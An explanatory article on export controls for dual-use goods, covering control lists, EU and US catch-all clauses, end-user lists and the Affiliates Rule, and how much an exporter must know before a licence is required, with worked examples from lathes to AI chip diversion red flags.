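# End-use assurances, servicing limits and catch-all clauses for dual-use goods outside export control lists

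## Control lists and what they leave out

Export control laws require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Dual-use goods, software and technology are a harder case than arms because they have both civil and military uses. A machine tool, for example, can cut parts for a car engine or for a missile. Governments control dual-use items mainly through official control lists of items that need an export licence because of their technical properties. A licence permits the export of a stated item to a stated buyer. An item that matches no entry on the list can ordinarily leave the country without a licence.

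Many goods with military uses match no entry on a control list. Governments have a second set of instruments for these goods, based on who buys an item and what for. A catch-all clause requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use (its final purpose) or its end user (whoever finally uses it). An end-use assurance is a written promise, from the buyer or the buyer's government, about who will use an item, where and how. Officials sometimes visit after delivery to check whether the promise is being kept. A government can also restrict servicing, meaning the maintenance, repair, spare parts, software updates and technical help that follow a sale. On 19 November 2026 the United States extended end-use control beyond goods to computing power that customers rent over a network, including the power of AI accelerators, which are chips built to train and run AI models.

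### Who writes the lists

Four groups of states decide most of what goes on the control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group nuclear items, the Australia Group chemical and biological items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime missiles and the means to make them. None of the four is based on a treaty. Each group's members adopt a common list by consensus, and each government then writes it into its own law. In its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, the Wassenaar Arrangement gives its purpose as preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods.

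The European Union's control list is Annex I to its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, Annex I has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and the current edition took effect on 20 November 2026. The European Commission amends it each year, after which the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object. Either can extend that period by two months. National authorities issue the licences, and member states can also keep their own lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published these national lists together in July 2026, which allows one member state to require a licence for an item on another's list.

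The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, which is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) governing dual-use exports. Each entry has a five-character code. In 2B001, for instance, the 2 stands for materials processing, the B for production and test equipment, and the last three digits for the particular entry. The EU uses the same scheme, and many codes match because both lists are based on the same regimes. Items that fall under the EAR but match no entry, which would include most goods in a shop, are labelled EAR99.

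### Licences, and the moves that need them

An exporter whose goods match a list entry may still not need a licence. Each American entry gives its reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear proliferation, and the exporter checks a Country Chart to see whether they apply to the destination. Some entries also have exceptions. For example, certain gear-finishing machines can go to some countries without a licence if the shipment is worth no more than $5,000. One of the EU's standing permissions, EU001, covers most of Annex I for exports to nine destinations, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. An exporter who meets its conditions needs no individual licence.

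American law also applies to items after they have left the country, and it distinguishes exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export, in the simplest case, is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS's *Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, or the release of controlled technology or source code to a person from a third country, even if nothing is physically shipped. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. A machine can therefore undergo a transfer without being moved if its owner starts making something else with it.

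These terms had to be clarified before exporters could rely on them. Arms exports fall under separate US regulations, and a rule in the Federal Register (2016), the government's official gazette, acknowledged that the two sets of regulations "often use different words, or the same words differently" for similar purposes. The definition of in-country transfer given above dates from that year.

### A lathe on either side of the line

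A list entry is mostly a set of numbers. Lathes, which shape metal by turning it against a cutter, are a good example because they are common and the best of them matter for making weapons. The figures here come from *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, as it stood on 12 August 2026.

Entry 2B001.a covers lathes with at least two axes that can move together under computer control, if the "unidirectional positioning repeatability" is 0.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) or less along a linear axis shorter than one metre. For axes of a metre or more, the limit is 1.1 micrometres. Repeatability is how closely the moving part returns to the same point when it approaches from the same side each time, so a smaller figure means a more precise machine.

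The entry therefore covers a lathe at 0.8 micrometres but not one at 1.0. The second lathe may still be listed, though, because further entries below this one use a different measure, positioning accuracy, which is roughly how far the machine ends up from where its program sent it. The table covers four lathes with short axes, all of which can machine diameters above 35 millimetres and lack the special features that some entries name separately.

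| Lathe | Entry | Reasons for control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability 0.8 µm | 2B001.a | National security, nuclear proliferation, anti-terrorism |
| Repeatability 1.0 µm, accuracy 4 µm | 2B201.a (accuracy better than 4.5 µm) | Nuclear proliferation, anti-terrorism |
| Repeatability 3 µm, accuracy 10 µm | 2B991.c (accuracy better than 15 µm) | Anti-terrorism only |
| Repeatability 6 µm, accuracy 20 µm | None: EAR99 | None from the list |

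When anti-terrorism is the only ground for control, exporters need a licence for only a handful of countries, so in practice the third lathe can be exported almost as freely as the fourth.

A builder may also test five machines of a model and use their average as the model's stated value, instead of testing every machine. An individual machine from a model stated at 1.0 micrometres can therefore perform better than the 0.9 threshold. The list makes some allowance for this, since the builder should reaffirm the figure every eighteen months for any model that misses the threshold by 0.7 micrometres or less. But the parts a lathe can make do not change abruptly at 0.9 micrometres, so a patient buyer can still get much of the capability from machines just outside the entry.

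### Why goods stay off the lists

Control lists leave out some goods because they are widely traded for ordinary uses. Armies need tyres, cable and connectors, but no regime wants to license the world's trade in them. Some entries make exceptions for the same reason. 2B001 excludes machines built only to make crankshafts, gears, engraved jewellery or dental prostheses, and its lathe paragraph excludes certain lathes for contact lenses, however precise they are. Goods can also become ordinary over time. For example, the EU's 2026 revision dropped its entries for underwater vision and lighting systems.

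Other goods belong to a listed type but fall below the technical threshold for control. Their status can change when the threshold does, even if the product stays the same. According to National Law Review, Annex I used to cover rechargeable battery cells above 350 watt-hours per kilogram and now covers only those above 500. A cell at 400 was therefore listed on 19 November 2026 and unlisted the next day. The power threshold for the main class of single-mode industrial lasers doubled from one kilowatt to two, although models with a very narrow spectrum still fall under lower limits. Chips also have thresholds, based on computing power. The limits for machine tools, by contrast, hardly change. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists well over a hundred changes, and the only one to the machine tool entry, 2B001, concerns where the list defines two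 terms.

The remaining goods are off the lists because the lists are updated late or because the regimes cannot agree. Even changes that everybody agrees on can take many months to reach the lists. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which revised the EU list, appeared on 14 November 2025 and took effect the next day. Among other changes, it carried over a missile-technology list that the regime had dated 14 March 2024, twenty months earlier.

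Disagreement is a worse problem, because consensus gives every member a veto. In a white paper of January 2024, the Commission pointed to reports that Russia, a Wassenaar member, had blocked controls on emerging technologies, which also kept them out of Annex I. On 23 May 2025 the EU member states confirmed commitments of their own, and the 2025 revision placed the resulting entries in a new "500 series" that applies only in the EU and includes quantum computers and very powerful chips. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes these as risks that the regimes could not agree on unanimously but that the member states endorsed. A second batch of entries followed in 2026, after further commitments in April.

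The regimes still work. Wassenaar's members met in Vienna in December 2025 and updated their lists, and most of the EU's 2026 amendments, including the looser battery and laser limits, came from the regimes. The veto seems to have held up control of new technology, where a late entry does the most harm. The EU-only entries used as a workaround bind exporters in the EU, and they deny an item to a buyer only to the extent that other supplier countries adopt matching entries. Some have done so. For example, the American list has an entry for certain metal 3D printers, 2B910, and the EU's 500 series has one for additive manufacturing equipment, 2B510.

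### Iraq and the turn to end use

Iraq's purchases in the 1980s forced governments to extend export controls beyond lists. Iraq bought machine tools, chemical plant and electronics from companies in West Germany, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and declared civil purposes for much of this equipment. Some of these goods were on control lists, but many were unlisted or fell below a control threshold and still served its weapons programmes. United Nations inspectors pieced together the extent of the trade after the Gulf War of 1991.

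Germany was the most embarrassed, since German companies had also helped build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya. In the early 1990s it began to require licences for unlisted goods that the exporter knew were destined for certain arms projects. The United States announced its Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990, applying the same idea to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. The EU put a catch-all clause into Article 4 of its first common dual-use regulation, adopted in 1994, and the clause remains in Article 4 of the present regulation.

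The clauses have since expanded unevenly. A rule in the Federal Register (2008) clarified that once BIS tells an exporter that a shipment needs a licence on end-use grounds, the shipment must stop, even if it is already in transit or the goods are on no control list. According to a European Commission notice (2026), the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia require a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds for suspecting a prohibited use, a lower threshold than knowing of one.

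### Three different gaps

A control system built on lists and shipments can fail in three ways that need different remedies, but accounts of Iraq's purchases usually focus on unlisted goods.

The simplest gap is the unlisted item. The EAR99 lathe in the table can go to a missile factory, and only facts about the buyer, not measurements of the lathe, will reveal a problem. Catch-all clauses exist for such cases, and how well they work depends on how good the exporter's or the government's information is.

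A listed item can also be put to a use that nobody foresaw when it was sold. Suppose that BIS licenses a lathe at 0.8 micrometres for a maker of medical implants, and that four years later the company changes hands and starts turning parts for guided weapons. Under US law the change is an in-country transfer and may need a new licence, but usually nobody in Washington knows that it has happened. The same is true of diversion, where an item reaches a user, place or use other than the declared one. End-use assurances and visits after delivery are meant to help the government find out about such changes. Servicing is another way to find out, because a precision machine eventually needs its maker's help.

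Some activities are not exports. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 734* lists a section of the EAR headed "Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers", but the wider difficulty is conduct that the definitions of those three terms were not written for. The definitions usually concern an item that goes somewhere or changes hands. A customer who rents time on AI accelerators in a foreign data centre, for example, sends in data and gets results back. The chips may be listed, and their export to the data centre may have been properly licensed, but they stay where they are, and the data centre continues to own and run them.

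## Catch-all clauses and end-user lists

Catch-all clauses address the simplest of these gaps, goods that are not on a control list. Each clause must specify which uses or buyers trigger it, which goods and destinations it covers, and how much an exporter must know before having to act. The EU and the United States set these terms differently, and a few words in a clause often determine whether a shipment needs a licence.

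### The three uses in the EU clause

Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies to dual-use items outside Annex I when they are or may be meant, wholly or partly, for one of three uses:

- Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles able to deliver them. Almost any contribution counts, from development to storage and maintenance, and the destination makes no difference.
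- A "military end-use", if the buying country or the destination is under an arms embargo.
- Parts for military items that earlier left the member state without a licence, or in breach of one. Ordinary bearings for a smuggled armoured vehicle would qualify, even in a country with no embargo.

The definition of "military end-use" covers three cases: building the goods into an item on a member state's military list; using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such items; and using unfinished products in a plant that makes them. An army's use of a civilian product falls outside the definition, because all three cases concern making or maintaining arms.

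The embargo condition narrows the clause further. An embargo counts only if it rests on a decision or common position of the EU Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a declaration by heads of government in June 1989, after the Tiananmen Square killings, so on the plain wording it is doubtful whether China meets the condition.

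### Who has to act

If the authority informs the exporter that the goods are, or may be, intended for one of the three uses, the export needs a licence. The exporter must then apply for a licence or drop the sale.

An exporter that finds out for itself has a lighter duty, which arises only once it is aware that the goods *are* intended for such a use. It must then notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

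An exporter that only suspects a prohibited use has no duty under the regulation itself, but Article 4(3) lets each member state require a licence when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" such a use. Denmark requires one and the Netherlands does not, according to the Commission's *Information Note* on national measures (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Suppose a trading company in an embargoed country asks a Danish firm and a Dutch firm for the same unlisted test instruments, and both notice that the delivery address is next to an artillery works. The Danish firm needs a licence, but the Dutch firm can ship unless what it has seen already counts as awareness of a prohibited use or its authority intervenes.

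### Surveillance tools and national lists

Article 5 applies the same three levels of information to unlisted cyber-surveillance items, meaning dual-use items specially designed to monitor people covertly through their data. It applies when the items are for use in internal repression or in serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, even if there is no embargo. An ordinary network tool that a police force uses against dissidents is probably outside Article 5, because its maker did not specially design it for covert monitoring. The Commission publishes a licence requirement for a type of transaction, addressed to exporters across the EU, only if all the member states agree, so any state can again veto it.

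Under Article 9, a member state can ban exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence for them, on grounds of public security or human rights. Member states use this power to create their national lists. Italy, for example, requires a licence for petrol aircraft engines and their parts when the final destination is Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.

Other member states can apply these entries case by case under Article 10. Italy's decree does not bind a Croatian exporter of the same engines, but the exporter needs a licence if the Croatian authority informs it that its shipment may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. This became possible only on 20 October 2023, when the Commission first published the national lists together, according to the University of Liège's European Studies Unit (ESU, 2023).

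### The American clauses

The American clauses are in part 744 of the EAR. Three concern weapons of mass destruction: § 744.2 covers nuclear uses, § 744.3 missiles and long-range drones, and § 744.4 chemical and biological weapons. They apply to any item under the EAR, including EAR99 goods, with some exemptions for allied countries. An exporter that knows of such a use needs a licence at once, whereas a European exporter in the same position notifies its authority and waits for a decision. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable. BIS can also send an "is informed" notice, which has much the same effect as a letter from a European authority.

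The military clause, § 744.21, has a broader trigger than its EU counterpart. A military end use includes anything that supports the operation, maintenance, repair, development or production of military items. A sale to a "military end user" triggers the clause whatever the goods are for. That term covers armed services, national police, government intelligence bodies, and anyone whose activities are meant to support military end uses.

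The goods covered, however, differ sharply by country. For Russia and Belarus, the clause covers nearly everything under the EAR, apart from goods such as food and medicine. For China and a few other countries, including Burma, it covers only the items in a supplement to part 744. These items all have entries on the Commerce Control List, usually lightly controlled ones, so EAR99 goods are excluded. For China, § 744.21 is hardly a catch-all, because it adds a licence requirement to listed goods that could otherwise be exported without one.

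Section 744.22 closes part of that gap. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, if the exporter knows it is for military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or certain other countries. Section 744.23 takes the same approach to supercomputers and advanced chip-making.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan and the United Kingdom have both widened their military clauses in recent years, in opposite ways.

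Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) changed its rules on 9 October 2025. Until then, an exporter sending unlisted goods to most countries needed a licence on conventional-weapons grounds only if METI had told it that one was required. Now, for a set of goods that METI considers especially useful for weapons, exporters must check the use and the buyer themselves. METI can also require a licence for shipments to trusted partners if it fears that the goods will be passed on.

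The United Kingdom widened its clause in May 2022, adding China to the destinations and adding use by armed forces, police and security services to the arms-making uses in the EU definition. The wider version applies only when the government has informed the exporter. Exporters therefore don't have to judge for themselves whether it applies, but the control depends entirely on what the government has found out.

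| Clause | Trigger | Items | Destinations | What the exporter must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4(1)(b) | Making, testing or maintaining arms | All unlisted dual-use items | Countries under an arms embargo | Informed: needs a licence. Aware: must notify. Suspects: depends on national law |
| US, § 744.21 | Military use or military buyer | Russia and Belarus: nearly all. Others: the supplement only | Russia, Belarus, China and a few others | Knowledge, or notice from BIS |
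| US, § 744.22 | Military intelligence use or buyer | All items under the EAR | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Knowledge, or notice from BIS |
| Japan, since October 2025 | Developing, making or using conventional weapons | Specified goods for most countries, nearly all for those under a UN arms embargo | Nearly all, but trusted partners only on notice | What the documents or the buyer reveal, or notice from METI |
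| UK, wider version since May 2022 | Use by armed forces, police or security services | Unlisted items, except medical supplies, food and consumer goods | Embargoed countries and China | Notice from the government |

### A lorry, a drone and a test bench

Suppose the army of a country under an EU arms embargo orders ordinary lorries to carry troops. Article 4 does not cover the sale, because the army is not building the lorries into weapons or using them to make weapons. It would cover the sale if the army planned to mount rocket launchers on the lorries and the exporter or its authority knew. Under § 744.21, an American exporter needs a licence to sell the same lorries to the Russian army. It does not need one to sell EAR99 lorries to the Chinese army, unless BIS sends a notice or the buyer is on one of the lists described below. The British government could require a licence in both cases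 by informing the exporter.

Germany controls exports of lorries suited to military use by listing their technical features and destinations. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, its national list includes all-wheel-drive lorries with a payload above one tonne if they are going to North Korea, and lorries with three or more axles and a permitted weight above 20 tonnes if they are going to Iran. For Iran, Libya, Myanmar, North Korea and Somalia, it also includes any lorry with at least one military feature, such as mountings for guns or camouflage netting, or the ability to ford water 1.2 metres deep. These controls apply even if the buyer is a civilian, so nobody has to prove military use, but they cover only the listed vehicles and countries.

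An off-the-shelf camera drone is a harder case because soldiers can quickly turn it into a weapon. Flying it unmodified for scouting falls outside the EU definition of military end-use. If a workshop fits a grenade release, the result is arguably a military item with a civilian drone built into it, and Article 4 would then apply. But the modification happens after the sale, so the clause works only if somebody knew of the plan beforehand. Under the American rules, the outcome can depend on which military unit places the order. If the drone is EAR99, a sale to a Chinese infantry unit falls outside § 744.21, but a sale to a Chinese military intelligence unit falls under § 744.22.

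The test bench is for a factory in an embargoed country that makes axles for buses and armoured vehicles. Article 4 of the EU regulation covers goods intended "in part" for a military end use, so the clause applies if the bench tests armoured-vehicle axles even one day a week, but not if it only ever tests bus axles. The definition of military end use is broader for unfinished products. It refers to their use in a plant that makes military items, so read literally it covers castings that end up in the buses.

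Under American law, a company that makes parts for armoured vehicles is probably a military end user. If it is, selling it a covered item requires a licence even when the item is for its bus production line. For China, the supplement listing covered items includes vibration test equipment, but a test bench classified as EAR99 would not be covered.

### The training aircraft for Myanmar

A case now before the EU's Court of Justice concerns how far these definitions extend. An Austrian company wants to export training aircraft, parts and technology to Myanmar, where military pilots would use the aircraft for basic training. The law firm CMS describes the aircraft as designed for general pilot training and aerobatics, with no military components. Austria at first approved the export, but after some of the goods had left, it blocked the rest.

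Myanmar is under an arms embargo, but teaching pilots to fly does not fit easily into the Article 4 definition, which concerns making and maintaining arms. Austria relied on human rights grounds under Article 9. That article applies only to dual-use items, and the company argues that its aircraft are purely civilian. It says that basic training is the same for civilian and military pilots, and that converting the aircraft would mean adapting their electronics. The authority replies that the aircraft could be fitted out for surveillance flights and that, even without conversion, soldiers could use them to observe an area through the window.

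Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the court, sided with the authority on this point on 24 September 2026. Legal 500's *How A Trouser Button Becomes A Dual-use Item Before The CJEU* (2026) explains that in her view any link between an item's possible uses and the armed forces is enough. She rejected the Dutch government's argument that the item must make a significant contribution to military capability. Her reading could cover even a trouser button, which Nikita Khrushchev reportedly called dual-use because a soldier without one must hold up his trousers and cannot shoot.

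The judges have not yet ruled, though they usually follow such opinions. If they follow this one, the term "dual-use item" will exclude very little, and the catch-all clauses will have to be limited by their other conditions, which are the use, the destination and what the exporter knows. Under Article 9, the authority would still have to show that public security or human rights are at stake.

### Lists of buyers

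End-user lists restrict exports to named parties. The best known is the US Entity List, a supplement to part 744 of the EAR that names companies, institutes and people whom an interagency committee considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. For many entries the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, so even EAR99 screws need a licence. The listed party's name on the order triggers the requirement, so the exporter's knowledge of the end use hardly matters.

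A separate Military End-User List includes some of the buyers covered by § 744.21, but an exporter must still consider whether an unlisted buyer is a military end user. Japan has a Foreign End User List, and the EU names certain buyers in its sanctions laws, but Regulation 2021/821 has no general list of this kind.

A subsidiary that was a separate legal person was not covered by the American lists merely because its parent was listed. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some companies got round the lists by forming affiliates and trading through them.

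BIS tried to end this with the Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. Under the rule, a company is subject to Entity List restrictions if listed parties, or unlisted companies restricted because of who owns them, together own at least 50 percent of it (Federal Register, 2025). The same ownership test applies to parties on the Military End-User List and to people and companies under certain US financial sanctions.

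National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed parties whose stakes of 30 and 20 percent together reach the 50 percent threshold. Stakes held through other companies also count. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a factory, the factory is covered, although the listed company's economic share in it is only a quarter. A factory in which the listed company holds 49 percent and appoints the whole board is not covered, because the rule depends on ownership, not control. Companies in the United States are exempt. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that where the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if they come from the smaller shareholder.

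The rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it as part of a trade truce with China, which in return suspended restrictions on its exports of rare earth minerals. BIS stayed the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and amended the regulations to bring it back the next day. After the two governments extended the truce, BIS published a further stay on 9 November 2026, which runs through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS left the rule's text unchanged, and it will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again.

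In the meantime, an unlisted subsidiary is not restricted just because of who owns it. Lawyers disagree about which duties exporters still have. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that exporters must still resolve doubts when they know that a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much. That seems inconsistent with the first stay, in which BIS said it was suspending all the rule's changes to the EAR. The advice is still prudent, because part ownership by a listed company can be a sign of diversion under the ordinary rules.

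BIS expected the one-year suspension of the rule to reduce licence applications by only 245. The main burden on exporters is therefore probably tracing who owns their customers and losing sales they give up without applying for a licence. The suspension also made the rule a bargaining chip, which is awkward for a control that BIS justified on security grounds. Exporters have had to prepare for the rule twice, on a timetable set by trade talks.

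### Twenty-seven versions of one clause

Exporters in different member states face different duties under the same EU clause. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, 16 member states, as of May 2026, require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion under Article 4(3), counting Belgium, where only Flanders and Wallonia do so. The other 11, which include some of the largest exporters in the EU, are Germany, Estonia, Greece, Spain, France, Cyprus, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia.

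Ten of the 27 states apply the suspicion test to cyber-surveillance items. Nineteen have taken measures under Article 9. Eight states, including Italy and Sweden, use all three powers, while Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia use none.

More states now use these powers. WorldECR's *EU charts Member State implementation of new dual-use regulation measures* (2022) reported in February 2022 that few countries had the suspicion test for ordinary dual-use items, and named seven. The Netherlands was one of them, but it no longer appears among the 16. National Law Review's *EU Member States Implement Additional Measures to Regulate Export of Non-Listed Dual-Use* (2024) counted 15 states with Article 9 measures in October 2024. It also counted five with the suspicion test for cyber-surveillance, which is half the present number.

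These counts are only a rough guide to how strict a country is. Germany has not adopted the suspicion test, but its exporters, like all EU exporters, must still apply for a licence if the authority informs them that goods may be meant for an end use of concern, and must notify the authority if they are aware of such a use. Germany also has a long national list and a power to stop individual transactions. Another German rule covers unlisted goods for nuclear installations in nine countries, including Israel, Jordan and Pakistan, once the authority has informed the exporter. Bulgaria counts as using Article 9 because its government may impose national controls, but the note records no Bulgarian list.

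It is hard to explain why Estonia, Greece and Spain have a suspicion test for brokers, who arrange sales between countries outside the EU, but not for their own exporters. National lists also differ in kind. Lithuania bans a range of goods, including metal-cutting lathes of any precision, from leaving through its road crossings to non-EU countries. Latvia's list includes air guns above 12 joules, and Spain's includes equipment for jamming drones.

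### The complaint from exporters

Exporters object that they cannot plan around such clauses. An authority can impose a licence requirement shortly before a shipment leaves, on goods that needed no licence when the company signed the contract. In Austria the authority first decides that a licence is needed, which the company can appeal, and only then decides whether to grant it. Legal 500 reports that this can take months, if not years, and that the same item may need a licence in one member state but not in a neighbouring one. The regulation's preamble calls for harmonised licensing conditions to avoid distorting competition, but Article 4(3) works against that aim. The Commission is evaluating the regulation and, in a consultation that closed on 15 October 2026, asked how uniformly national authorities apply the rules, according to Mondaq's *EU-kommissionen utvärderar reglerna om produkter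 med dubbla användningsområden* (2026).

There are fairly good reasons for catch-all clauses to be unpredictable. If exporters could predict exactly what a clause covered, it would work like a list, and buyers could order goods just outside it, as with the lathes at 0.9 micrometres. Authorities also act on intelligence that they cannot publish in advance. The uncertainty is greatest when an exporter has to judge its own suspicions. A company can ship if it has had no letter from the authorities and has no reason to think anything is wrong.

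The uneven use of catch-all controls across the EU is harder to defend. Member states must share information about the licence requirements they impose, unless the case is too sensitive. Before licensing a transaction essentially identical to one that another state has refused, a member state must consult the state that refused it, but can then go ahead. This makes it harder for a buyer refused in Vienna to get the same goods from Milan. But goods mostly move freely within the EU, and states only have to consult each other after a refusal. If a Danish firm becomes suspicious and quietly turns down an order without applying for a licence, other authorities see no refusal, and the buyer can try a Dutch supplier the next day.

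## When an exporter counts as knowing

Most catch-all clauses apply only when the exporter knows something about the buyer's plans. Exporters are seldom certain, and some would rather not find out, so the law has to settle how sure an exporter must be and how to treat deliberate ignorance.

### Four grades of knowledge

The EU and American catch-all clauses together distinguish four levels of knowledge. The table compares the consequences of each level for the unlisted goods these clauses cover.

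| What the exporter has | EU, Article 4 | US, part 744 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the authority | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Positive knowledge of the use | Must notify the authority, which decides | Needs a licence |
| Awareness that the use is highly probable | No separate grade | Counts as knowledge: needs a licence |
| Grounds for suspicion | Needs a licence only in states that have adopted the suspicion test | Must resolve the doubt before shipping |

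Article 10, which covers items on other member states' national lists, applies only when the competent authority has informed the exporter that the items are or may be intended for a use of concern. Bird & Bird's *New EU export controls* points out that the exporter has no duty of due diligence under this article.

### The American and European wording

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts, or wilfully avoided learning others, is enough to infer that awareness. The same definition governs phrases such as "reason to know". An exporter who carelessly misses something therefore does not automatically count as knowing it, even if they had reason to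 know it in the ordinary sense, although an investigator may find carelessness hard to distinguish from avoidance.

The "high probability" wording comes from American anti-bribery law, as Carlson and Huneke explain in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*. It has been in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act since 1988 and in the EAR since 1996. Prosecutors in bribery cases have used circumstantial evidence to prove that a defendant was aware of a high probability of corruption. One defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state, that privatisations there were especially prone to it, and that the press had accused his partner of it. He had also put shell companies between himself and the partner. Carlson and Huneke, a consultant and a lawyer, expect BIS to build export cases in the same way.

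Regulation 2021/821 does not define "aware". The fullest official explanation is in the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024). Under the guidelines, an exporter is aware if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. The mere possibility of misuse is not enough, but exporters are expected to have taken steps to learn enough to assess the risk. The guidelines were written for surveillance tools, though they note that Article 4 uses the same term. Article 5 refers to the exporter's "due diligence findings" and Article 4 does not, so it is less clear how much an exporter of ordinary test instruments must investigate.

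### Red flags and the duty to ask

A red flag is a sign that a sale may involve a prohibited use, user or destination. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists 29, the last of which is suspended along with the Affiliates Rule. Some describe an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Others describe odd behaviour, such as a buyer declining routine installation, offering cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance, or naming a freight forwarder as the final destination.

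An exporter that sees no red flag can generally rely on what the customer says without checking it. Once a flag appears, the exporter must ask about the use, the user or the destination. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the flag. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the sale or send BIS the facts, usually in a licence application, and wait. An exporter that ships with the flag unexplained risks a later finding that it had knowledge.

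Whether an explanation resolves a red flag depends on the circumstances. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), a proposed rule that never took effect, gives the example of a customer who suddenly changes the delivery address. The change is a red flag, but a recent fire at the original site would explain it. BIS also expected a manufacturer of specially ordered equipment to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods.

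Exporters may not avoid red flags by keeping customers from discussing them, which BIS calls self-blinding. Its example is a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the end use. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. Senior managers also cannot rely on their own ignorance of a red flag, because BIS may attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm.

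It is debatable how far that attribution extends. BIS charged a company called Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge, and Export Law Blog objects that the EAR definition does not address when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. BIS gives its view on employees in guidance that, by its own terms, does not change or interpret the EAR. GW Thompson Law raises a similar doubt about a tip-off from an outside source, because the charging letter in that case did not address whether the recipient had read the tip-off.

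### The list for advanced chips

For advanced AI chips, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven red flags and a set of checks. Most of these chips are listed items, but the guidance is a good example of red flags written for one product. The first three checks on a new customer are:

- Date of incorporation, and in particular whether the company was founded after October 2022, when the United States first restricted these chips.
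- Ownership, including whether the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Line of business, and whether it fits the order.

Suppose a company in Malaysia, founded in March 2023, orders 500 servers. Its directors used to sell office furniture, and it refuses to say where its parent company has its headquarters. The founding date is weak evidence. A company set up to buy restricted chips for somebody else would probably be new, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and many honest companies entered the AI business soon afterwards. The directors' background is odd, though the customer could address this by showing a data centre with enough power and cooling for the servers. The refusal to say where the parent is based is the most serious sign, and BIS lists a refusal of this kind as a red flag.

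### How probable is "highly probable"?

Invented figures can illustrate how much a red flag should worry a seller. Suppose 2 percent of orders for a product come from buyers who plan to divert it, and a certain flag appears on 60 percent of those orders and 5 percent of honest ones. Out of 20,000 orders, 400 come from diverters and 19,600 from honest buyers. The flag appears on 240 of the diverters' orders and 980 of the honest ones, so an order with the flag has a 240 in 1,220 chance of coming from a diverter, or about 20 percent.

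Suppose a second flag occurs at the same rates, independently of the first. Among orders with the first flag, it appears on 144 of the 240 diverted orders and 49 of the 980 others, so an order with both flags has a 144 in 193 chance of diversion, or about 75 percent. Each flag multiplies the odds of diversion by twelve, because it appears on 60 percent of diverted orders and 5 percent of the others. The odds rise from 1:49 before either flag is considered to 12:49 with one flag and 144:49 with both.

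Twenty percent is not a high probability on any ordinary reading. Seventy-five percent is harder to judge, because the EAR give no number. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", meaning anything above 50 percent. It argued that this would change nothing in practice, since companies already treated the two as the same. Many commenters disagreed, most often objecting that BIS was changing the substance of the definition, and BIS withdrew the proposal (Federal Register, 2006). A seller at 75 percent could still argue that "high" means more than that, but it would be unwise to ship relying on that argument.

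The same seller's position under Article 4 is less clear. A 75 percent chance is well above a mere possibility, but it is not obviously positive knowledge. In a member state with the suspicion test, the seller would need a licence anyway.

The figures may explain why the duty to inquire starts well below a high probability of diversion. At 20 percent, four out of five flagged buyers are honest, so refusing them all would block a lot of legitimate trade. Ignoring the flag would let through 240 of the 400 diverters. Asking a few questions may separate the two groups, and a seller that gets an answer it can document can ship. If the seller sees the flag and refuses to ask, it gives BIS evidence of wilful avoidance, even though the chance of diversion was only one in five.

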